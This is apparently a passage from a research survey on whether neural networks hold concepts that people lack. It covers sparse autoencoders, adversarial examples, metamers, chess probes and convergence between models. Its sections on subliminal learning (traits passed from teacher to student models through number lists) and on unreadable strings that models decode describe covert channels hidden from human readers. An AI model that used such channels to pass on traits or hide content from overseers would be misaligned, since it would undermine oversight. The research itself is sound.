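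Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of this kind should name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, and state whether the model uses the feature or researchers can merely read it with a weighted sum. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The weekday circle, for example, is an exception only if the hypothesis requires one direction per feature. It lies in a flat plane, so researchers can still find it using only linear maps.

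None of these versions separates familiar content from unfamiliar content. The survey describes work by Jack Merullo and colleagues in which two language models stored the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. People understand both relations equally well. The difference seemed to depend on how often the training text mentioned the two related things together.

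Some of what a model represents may also fall outside the features researchers have found, since sparse autoencoders never reproduce activations perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained autoencoders accounted for about 85% of the variation in a model's activations. Versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values still accounted for 79%. Leaving little variation unexplained is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

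The remainder is not just noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of its size. The unpredicted part seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn than the predictable part did, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. But when researchers replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the unpredicted part still caused a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

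A code that isn't a sum of directions would probably end up in this unpredictable part, whether or not its content was familiar. The unpredictable part isn't yet a candidate for an unfamiliar concept by Pierucci and colleagues' criteria, which require a particular structure that researchers can find again and change with specific effects.

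## Distinctions that models use and people miss

A specific distinction that a model relies on and people don't draw would be a better candidate for an unfamiliar concept than the unexplained part of a network's activations. Researchers have found several possible cases in images, text and chess.

### Patterns in images that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. For example, an altered photo of a dog can look unchanged to a person but make a network switch its label from "dog" to "cat". Researchers tended to regard such mistakes as aberrations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the alteration instead adds real evidence for "cat" that people can't see.

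Researchers chose a new category for each photo in a collection, altered the photo until a trained network put it in that category, and changed its label to match. To a person, the results look like ordinary photos with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered photos and tested it on ordinary photos with the right labels. The table shows how often the new network was correct on two standard collections.

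| Training photos | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, same new category for all photos of one kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from ears and tails will call the dogs in the test "cats" and score below 10%. The new network scored higher, so it must have learned from the alterations.

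Ilyas and colleagues define features more broadly than interpretability researchers usually do, as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does so after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

Useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

Robust: average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

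The alterations exploit features that are useful but not robust. Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

Networks of other designs also learned from the altered photos, so the patterns aren't a quirk of the first network's weights. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that a network can't learn anything general from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that training on the apparently mislabelled images works. It also describes "adversarial bugs", which are examples that seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

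Even a pattern that many networks can use might not correspond to anything in the scene. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, distinguishes real features that only an "alien" kind of perception could detect from artefacts such as lens flares. A flare in a photo is good evidence of a bright light nearby, but its coloured discs were not in the scene. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't separate real features from artefacts, because the test photos came from the same collections as the training photos. A trace left by shrinking or compressing the photos would help a network classify both sets.

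*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of the features that adversarial examples exploit. If they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features.

The experiment shows that networks use evidence people can't see to sort photos into familiar categories, much as a dog might recognise its owner by smell. Using such evidence doesn't require an unfamiliar concept. One of the patterns the networks use might still mark a real property that nobody has a concept for. To show this, researchers would have to isolate the pattern and find out what it tracks outside the photos.

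### Whether people can guess a machine's mistakes

Adversarial examples seem alien partly because we assume that no person would make the same mistake. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this assumption in eight experiments. In the first, 200 people saw 48 abstract-looking images that a network had labelled as objects such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". For each image, they guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. The other label came from a different image in the set. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

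Most people also beat chance when the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel", and when they had to choose from all 48 labels. But with 48 labels, guessing gets only one image in 48 right on average, so someone who got just three or four right would be well above chance.

A later reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Someone might pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a yellowish blob without seeing anything else that the network responded to. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, among other things, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom agreed with the networks even on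 images that several networks confidently labelled the same way.

The principle of humanity would work well for vision networks if people could usually see why a network had made a mistake. Zhou and Firestone's results suggest that people can do this for some images at most. The results also have little bearing on the photos that Ilyas and colleagues altered, because those changes were almost invisible and Zhou and Firestone mostly used images with visible patterns.

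### Inputs that a network treats as the same

A network can also ignore a difference that people find obvious. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as equivalent. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They gave a network a natural image and recorded its activations at one stage of processing. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. Two inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage, so the network gives them the same label.

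People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They were less accurate on metamers from later stages, and near chance on the latest ones, many of which looked like noise. The same decline occurred with all ten standard vision networks in the study and with two networks that recognise spoken words. Changes to the networks' design or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were always much harder to recognise than natural images.

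Feather and colleagues found that the metamers that were hard for people to recognise tended to be hard for other networks too. This is evidence against the idea that the photo and its noisy metamer share a property that people miss, since we would expect other networks to detect such a property at least some of the time. People's mistakes on late-stage metamers also had no reliable pattern, so people don't seem to have picked up a faint common cue.

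These metamers are therefore better evidence of artefacts than of unfamiliar concepts. Training on natural images does little to make a network distinguish them from noise that it never encounters. The network more plausibly has a rough way of recognising birds that fails on very unusual inputs than a concept that covers both birds and certain kinds of noise. Attributing the broader concept to it is like translating "bok" as "cat, or small dog at dusk" because a speaker sometimes mistakes small dogs for cats at dusk.

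### Unreadable text with familiar content

Language models can extract information from text that looks like gibberish to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary sentences, such as one about the share price of a company called GoldMine. They shuffled the words and inserted exclamation marks, then repeatedly replaced one word or fragment at a time, keeping the changes that made two small language models more likely to translate the string back into the original. The GoldMine sentence became a jumble of computer code, German and a few surviving words such as "stock" and "last".

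Duan and colleagues then asked models plain English questions about these strings. Some were about invented facts, which models could not have learned in training, and others were simple maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used to create the strings.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
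| Shuffled words and exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 54% |

This code is unfamiliar, but its content is familiar because Duan and colleagues started with English sentences and searched for strings that models could turn back into them. Much of the code is also less strange than it looks. When the researchers removed pieces of the strings one at a time, the pieces from the original sentence generally had the largest effect on the model's activations. The search also worked much worse when it couldn't use the original words.

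The surviving words can't be the whole explanation, though, because models did much worse on the shuffled versions, which also contained the original words. The search must have found helpful fragments or a helpful order. Models could also learn some of these regularities. After training on unreadable maths problems, models answered 32% of new unreadable problems correctly, compared with 21% for models trained on ordinary versions.

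The model's interpretation of the unreadable string comes partly from the question. As the model processed the question, its activations for the string became more like those for the original sentence. Duan and colleagues caution that the string might not work like the original in an unrelated context. An interpreter who studied the string by itself could therefore miss how the model interprets it.

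### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text. In the basic experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any response containing anything but numbers and train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the rest. When they then ask for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than before.

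Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of this effect to a single direction in the activations. They gave a model many requests x to continue a list of numbers, and measured the average difference that the instruction made to its activations h:

v = average of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Adding v to a model without the owl instruction made its numbers pass on the trait, and removing v from a teacher with the instruction stopped almost all of the transfer to the student.

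Adding v makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student trains only on those numbers, but the easiest way to imitate them is to learn a direction much like v, which makes the student favour owls too.

The link between owls and particular numbers seems to be an accident of the model's weights rather than a learned association, such as a model that loves cats picking more nines because cats have nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reasoned that random noise in the weights should drown out learned associations. When they added the same noise to the teacher and the student, the trait passed on more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This doesn't prove that accidental links carry the whole signal, but it would be surprising if meaningful associations carried most of it.

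Accidental links would explain why Cloud and colleagues saw the trait pass between models with the same starting weights but not between unrelated models. This transfer depends strongly, but not entirely, on shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with controls trained on neutral numbers. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control did.

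In the small Pythia models, 97% of runs succeeded when the teacher and student came from the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of runs succeeded and the median gain was 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be very simple. They made new lists by drawing each number at random, in proportion to how often the teacher began a list with it. In Pythia, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A person could count the same frequencies but couldn't tell from them that the teacher loved owls. In OLMo models, the random lists kept only 5% to 36% of the effect, so more of the signal there must depend on how the numbers are combined.

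Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect usually weakened or disappeared if the student model's general instructions changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues later got the trait to pass on while training all the weights, so the add-on isn't essential.

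### Whether a signal that only a sibling can read has meaning

A signal can have meaning even if very few can read it. A letter in a secret code still means something if only the sender and one friend have the key, and shared weights work somewhat like a key. But the friend learns what the letter says by decoding it. Training on the teacher's numbers makes the student model more like its teacher, without the student working out from them that the teacher loves owls.

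Researchers can nevertheless use a related model to translate these distinctions. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for an instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the teacher's numbers. They first found a list of numerical values that worked well in place of an instruction. They then asked the same model to put those values into words, and kept the wordings that best predicted the teacher's numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting instruction named the right animal. For one set of cat data, the instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

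Researchers can check this translator's report, unlike the one from Davidson's Saturnians. When Hu and colleagues gave the model the recovered instructions, it named the teacher's animal as its favourite 88% of the time.

Another method doesn't need the numbers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared the changes in a student's weights with the original model's representations of 12,688 English words. The student's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten".

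The same study found that "loves cats" can be a poor translation of what the student learns. Students whose teachers were told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The numbers seem to pass on the topic of cats more reliably than any attitude towards them. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

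Subliminal learning is therefore an unfamiliar code at most, since the concepts it passes on, such as cats or crimson, are ordinary. The numbers themselves probably aren't about cats. They carry information about the teacher, as a fingerprint carries information about who touched a glass, but neither the teacher nor the student uses them to represent anything. The direction v is more likely to have content, because it affects what the model says when someone asks about animals. It could also lead the model to say something false about them, whereas it is hard to see how a list of numbers could be wrong about cats.

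### Human concepts that fade in a chess network

One chess model seems to use human concepts less as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half). In early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

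Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations, but a drop in accuracy only shows that the probes are worse at detecting these six concepts there. The network may no longer need them. You can't tell from the total on a shopping bill which items someone bought, yet a total is not an alien concept. Similarly, the last layers of a chess network may mostly represent how good a move is, which is a familiar idea.

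The information could also still be there in another form or place. Two of the three kinds of probe used only the activation for the proposed move. The third kind used the activations for the whole board, but it was usually less accurate than the others even in early layers, so its failure in later layers is weak evidence that the concepts are gone.

High probe accuracy in early layers also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. The input lists every piece on the board, so the probe itself might be computing whether there is a knight outpost. Running the same probes on a network with random weights would help to test this. Lomasov and colleagues don't report this comparison or any interventions to test whether the concepts affect the choice of move.

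The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. The best probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They take drops like this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of general concepts. But they had trained these probes on ordinary chess positions, so the probes themselves may have learned patterns that don't carry over to Chess960. Training new probes on Chess960 positions didn't help much, but those probes had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from.

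To find a new concept, researchers would have to start from what the later layers contain. They could look for a direction that predicts the network's choices, check that changing it alters those choices in a specific way, and see whether strong players can describe what it tracks. Schut and colleagues took a similar approach with AlphaZero. This approach could show whether anything has replaced the human concepts in layer 15.

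## Evidence that models and people arrive at the same concepts

Invisible patterns in photos and fading chess concepts suggest that people and networks sometimes use different concepts. But there are general reasons to expect their concepts to agree, since both deal with the same world and language models learn about it from people. Researchers have tested this expectation by comparing models with one another and with human judgments.

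### Why a shared world might produce shared concepts

Davidson thought that communication gives people some shared content. Suppose a child says "cow" when she sees a cow. The cow causes her response, but so do the light from the cow, the image in her eye and the cow's parents. Davidson thought that if she were alone, nothing would settle which of these causes she was thinking about. Now suppose a second person responds to both the cow and the child. Different light reaches each of them, but their lines of sight meet at the cow, so they are both thinking about the cow. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson calls this triangulation.

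Ludwig (2011) objects in *Triangulation Triangulated* that two people's reactions always have many causes in common. If two people watching the news both gasp, the common causes include the picture on the screen, the signal, the television studio and the event in the report. The same problem arises when a person and a vision network respond to a photo of a dog, because the dog, the camera and the compressed image file all affect both responses. Triangulation therefore doesn't settle whether the network is tracking dogs or traces of compression.

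Even if triangulation works, it guarantees only that creatures who communicate can think about some of the same things. They might still classify those things differently. Triangulation also fits poorly with a model trained only on text, which never responds to a cow alongside a person. A chatbot that discusses a photo with its user is a closer fit.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a different argument, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which doesn't depend on communication. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. The gas in a balloon has a vast number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are nearly all that matters to the rest of the room. If X is the full state of the gas and Y is something at a distance, a summary S(X) is good enough when

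P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

Wentworth expects many kinds of learning system to find the same summaries, and expects these to include many human concepts.

But a summary's usefulness depends on what a system observes and needs to predict. The concept of a weed, for example, depends on what gardeners want. A model with more data than people have might also find a useful summary that people have missed. The unknown factor in Cappelen and Dever's lifespan example could be a natural abstraction of this kind. So the hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that models have untranslatable concepts, but it allows for unfamiliar ones.

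The simplest argument is that language models learn from human text. A model that couldn't tell casinos from hospitals would be bad at predicting what people write about them, so training rewards it for tracking the difference. This is a good reason to expect familiar concepts in language models whether or not Wentworth is right, but models may also learn unfamiliar ones. Text contains patterns that its writers never noticed, such as small differences in word frequency that can identify an author, and training rewards a model for using those too.

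### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If the world itself leads models to the same concepts, a model trained only on images should come to resemble one trained only on text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening and that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

They tested the idea on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

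score = average of (number of neighbours in common / 10)

If three of the ten neighbours of a lighthouse picture match, that picture contributes 0.3. With about a thousand pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or real disagreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks resembled one another more.

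Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically that, in an idealised world, some models trained to recognise which observations occur together end up with representations f such that

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

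Here P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together. The product is high if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions would follow the same pattern, and models trained on either would agree. Real pictures and text don't match up this neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

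Colour comes closer to the ideal case. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity of colours from how often they appear together in photos, and separately from language models. Both estimates roughly matched human colour perception. But people take the photos and write the text, so the match could reflect human interests as well as the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

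### Why larger models looked more alike than they were

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that larger models use more numbers to represent each item. With thousands of numbers per item and only 1,024 items, some patterns in one model will match patterns in another by chance.

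The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, and so more chances of a lucky match. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the best of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

To measure the effect of luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a lighthouse picture might go with a caption about football. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. They then corrected the real score s:

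corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, if the real score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20.

The correction greatly weakened the evidence that models converge in their overall arrangement of items. The correlation between one common measure of this convergence and language model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap depends on how many neighbours and items there are, so extra numbers in a model's representations don't inflate it.

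Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other. They found no such agreement about how far apart those items are. They say their hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one, since models that agreed about everything would also agree about which items are close to each other.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the real contrast is between links and distances. For each model, they found the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items into a single network. Although this network covers the whole collection, more capable models still tended to agree more about its links after the correction. Agreement fell when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match. Under a rule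 where a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 61%, only 35% of the original score remained, compared with 39% for nearest neighbours. A stricter rule was bound to lower agreement, but the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter.

The models are therefore a bit like a metro map and a street map of the same city, which show many of the same connections but different distances.

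### How fine the agreement is

Two models can easily pick the same neighbours when there are few to choose from. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, both models will group them together. In a collection of millions, the vision model might group cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model groups captions about the same make of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but 0.8% in one of 15 million. Part of the fall comes from scale, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer together. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.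 Fine distinctions are therefore shared mostly between models of the same kind, rather than between vision models and language models.

When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the earlier studies measured agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues add that we would expect such agreement from overlapping internet data.

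Poor captions explain some of the gap. Longer captions improved agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those with higher reasoning scores no longer matched vision models better. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, agreement between vision and language models remained well below agreement between models of the same kind.

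### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Apart from the colour example, these studies compare models only with other models. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. Something like this may already happen with photos, since networks of different designs can learn from patterns that people can't see. Convergence would then be evidence that the distinction isn't a quirk of one network, but it wouldn't be evidence that the distinction is a human concept.

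Similarity also doesn't settle what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that is similar to the puzzle about "bok". If two models each have a state that is active for dogs and for horses in poor light, they agree perfectly whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken or has a more contrived meaning, such as "dog or horse in poor light". They recommend studying what the rest of the model does with the state.

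A direct comparison with people is more informative. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. Llama 3 70B was right about 80% of the time after seeing one example and 89% after 24. The researchers then used the model's activations for each description to predict human judgments, and compared the results with those from FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

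| Human judgment | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two words are (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Which of three objects is the odd one out | 52% | 43% |
| Which category an object belongs to | 91% | 78% |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time, and differences between people limit the best possible score to about 68%. The model's activations could also be used to place things on scales, such as how large or fast an animal is. These placements correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on 48 of the 52 scales. This is strong evidence that text alone can teach a model a good deal about how people organise everyday objects.

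The model did worst on the odd-one-out task when people seemed to rely on colour or texture. This is compatible with the finding that language models arrange colours much as people do. A model can learn from text that orange is between red and yellow without learning the colour of every household object, since people rarely mention those colours.

Xu and colleagues also compared 67 models and found that those best at naming the concepts arranged them in similar ways. They caution that models may not rely on these representations when writing ordinary text.

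In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a weaker match within categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments. They grouped items that a model represented similarly and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

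People also regard some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether models represent "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, measured on the fixed numbers a model assigns to a word before processing any context. The correlations were generally even weaker in the later layers that best matched the human categories. But the test is narrow, because it only compares each item with the name of its category. Xu and colleagues obtained stronger results from full descriptions, which suggests that the method matters a great deal.

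Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more than people do. They scored each set of categories by adding two costs:

cost = bits needed to specify an item's group + average spread within groups

Recording which group an item belongs to takes one bit if eight items are split into two groups of four, and two bits if they are split into four pairs, but the items in each pair can be more alike. The models' groups had a lower combined total of bits and within-group differences than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency while people keep richer distinctions. The comparison favours the models, though, because the researchers formed the models' groups with a method designed to find tight clusters, while human categories such as furniture weren't designed that way. The result shows that human categories are not the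 most compact ones, but it is weaker evidence about which categories a model uses.

Both studies also start with things that people already have words for, so they could not have revealed a concept that people lack. A high score on common categories is also weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a person and a model sort 10,000 passages and disagree about only 20. They agree 99.8% of the time, but those 20 passages could be every example of a distinction that only the model draws. These tests could miss even a frequent distinction. The puzzling features in Gemma fire very often, but testing whether a model groups robins with penguins would not reveal them.

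## How human concepts enter interpretability methods

Tests that begin with words like "robin" and "furniture" can't reveal a concept that people lack. Many interpretability methods have a similar limitation, including some that seem to let a model's own concepts emerge. A researcher who finds only familiar concepts in a model may have used a method that can't detect unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing what to look for

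A probe can find only a concept that researchers have already thought of, because they must use it to label the training examples. Contrast pairs also require a concept in advance. To find a direction for flattery, researchers take a model's average activation on texts with flattery and subtract its average on similar texts without it. The subtraction yields a direction whatever they chose to contrast. Pierucci and colleagues list several methods that depend on human categories in this way. The method for finding "persona vectors" constructs the contrast from a description of a personality trait in ordinary language. Network Dissection compares the units of a vision model with a fixed list of visual concepts, including objects, textures and colours.

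A probe's label can be wrong even when the probe is accurate. Suppose a model represents whether most people would accept a statement, and a researcher trains a probe for truth on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". Most people accept the true sentences and reject the false ones, so the probe classifies every sentence correctly, and she reports that the model represents truth. She would discover her mistake only if she tested the probe on statements that are false but widely believed, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

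Still, choosing a label doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. For example, simple probes for black and white discs did badly on Othello-GPT. That failure didn't show which labels to try instead, so researchers had to come up with the idea of labeling discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

### The theory behind sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but its training relies on a theory of what a feature is. In the standard version, each feature's direction has length one and its strength z can't fall below zero. If ĥ is the reconstruction of an activation h, training minimises

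loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this method is committed to the theory that features are linear and rarely active.

The penalty can produce features that the model doesn't treat as units. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "red" and "car", and a text about a red car activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder with separate features for "red" and "car" can reconstruct this activation exactly, with a total strength of 2. A single "red car" feature that points halfway between them also reconstructs it exactly, but with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. If red cars are common in the training text and the list has room, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning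 this feature, even if the model always processes colours and vehicles separately. Someone who read the list would conclude that the model has a concept of red cars.

Instead of the penalty, some newer autoencoders use only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, and others set any feature strength below a threshold to zero. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, these designs assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important. The number of features also matters. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of features, suggests that larger autoencoders may divide concepts more finely, which could explain why their features were harder to interpret.

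None of these assumptions is about people, so a sparse autoencoder can find a pattern that nobody has a name for. The puzzling pair in Gemma came from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers rely more on human concepts in the next step, when they try to label the features.

### Labelling features and grading the labels

Researchers often use a language model to label a feature based on texts that strongly activate it. They can then grade the label, for instance by testing whether another model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

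The quality of a label depends on the explainer and on the texts it reads. *FADE* found that stronger explainers wrote better descriptions, and that 50 sample texts worked better than 15. Some features also got poor descriptions because the sample texts lacked the right material. One feature responded to new lines, but preparing the texts had removed them all. Someone who saw only that feature's low score might have mistaken ordinary formatting for an alien concept.

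The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) raises the possibility that explainers favour simple labels, such as city names, and miss abstract relations, such as subject-verb agreement. Since explainers learn from human writing, they also seem likely to favour concepts that people often write about.

Giving each unit a single label is another source of error. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) argues that one neuron often responds to several concepts, and presents a method that can give it several descriptions. This improves accuracy, but a long enough list of familiar concepts can describe almost any pattern. If a speaker says "bok" for cats and for small dogs at dusk, a list of both covers every use, although the speaker probably just means "cat" and mistakes the dogs for cats.

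The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests another way a label can be wrong. "Coffee" and "coffin" start with the same four letters, so a feature that activates on both might track spelling. The paper confirms that sparse autoencoders can extract meaningful features, but it requires that a feature both fit its description and function in the model's computation much as the concept does for people. A coffee feature, for example, should help the model predict words such as "cup" and "caffeine".

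Grading features by how easily someone can name them distorts the picture of a model. Suppose an autoencoder finds 500 familiar features and 500 unfamiliar ones, and researchers keep only those with a good label. If 80% of the familiar features and 10% of the unfamiliar ones pass, the researchers keep 400 familiar features and 50 unfamiliar ones, so about 89% of their list is familiar. If they also use these grades to choose between autoencoders, they will tend to pick the ones that find fewer unfamiliar features.

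Researchers can define and grade features without requiring that people be able to name them. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition doesn't require anyone to understand the property, but it would be hard to test without building the larger network.

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) proposed two scores for groups of images formed by a network. Learnability measures how well people can recognise new members of a group after seeing a few examples. Describability measures whether a short text can replace the examples. A group that people can learn but can't describe is a good candidate for an unfamiliar concept, and a method that scored groups only on whether people can name them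 would discard it.

### Whether researchers find only what they can name

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep reporting familiar concepts such as sentiment, truth and refusal when networks could organise information in a vast number of ways. They compare this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. They answer that most methods either look for concepts people already have or count a result as a success when someone can name it. The published findings are therefore a biased sample of what models represent.

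This is a good reason not to infer from the findings that models have only familiar concepts. But it isn't evidence of unfamiliar ones, because researchers would have reported much the same findings if models had none.

The charge also applies to some methods more than others. A probe can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder can. With autoencoders, much of the bias arises later, when researchers set aside features that lack good labels. This is easier to correct because researchers still have those features and can report how many there are, how often they fire and what removing them does.

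Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued in 2025 that no method can be free of theory, and they rejected the hope of understanding networks purely on their own terms, without human assumptions. Even a method that learns without labels needs assumptions about what counts as a feature. If a set of activations forms a perfectly round cloud, for example, any pair of perpendicular axes describes the cloud equally well, and the data can't determine which pair corresponds to the model's features. Choosing a pair requires a further assumption, such as sparsity.

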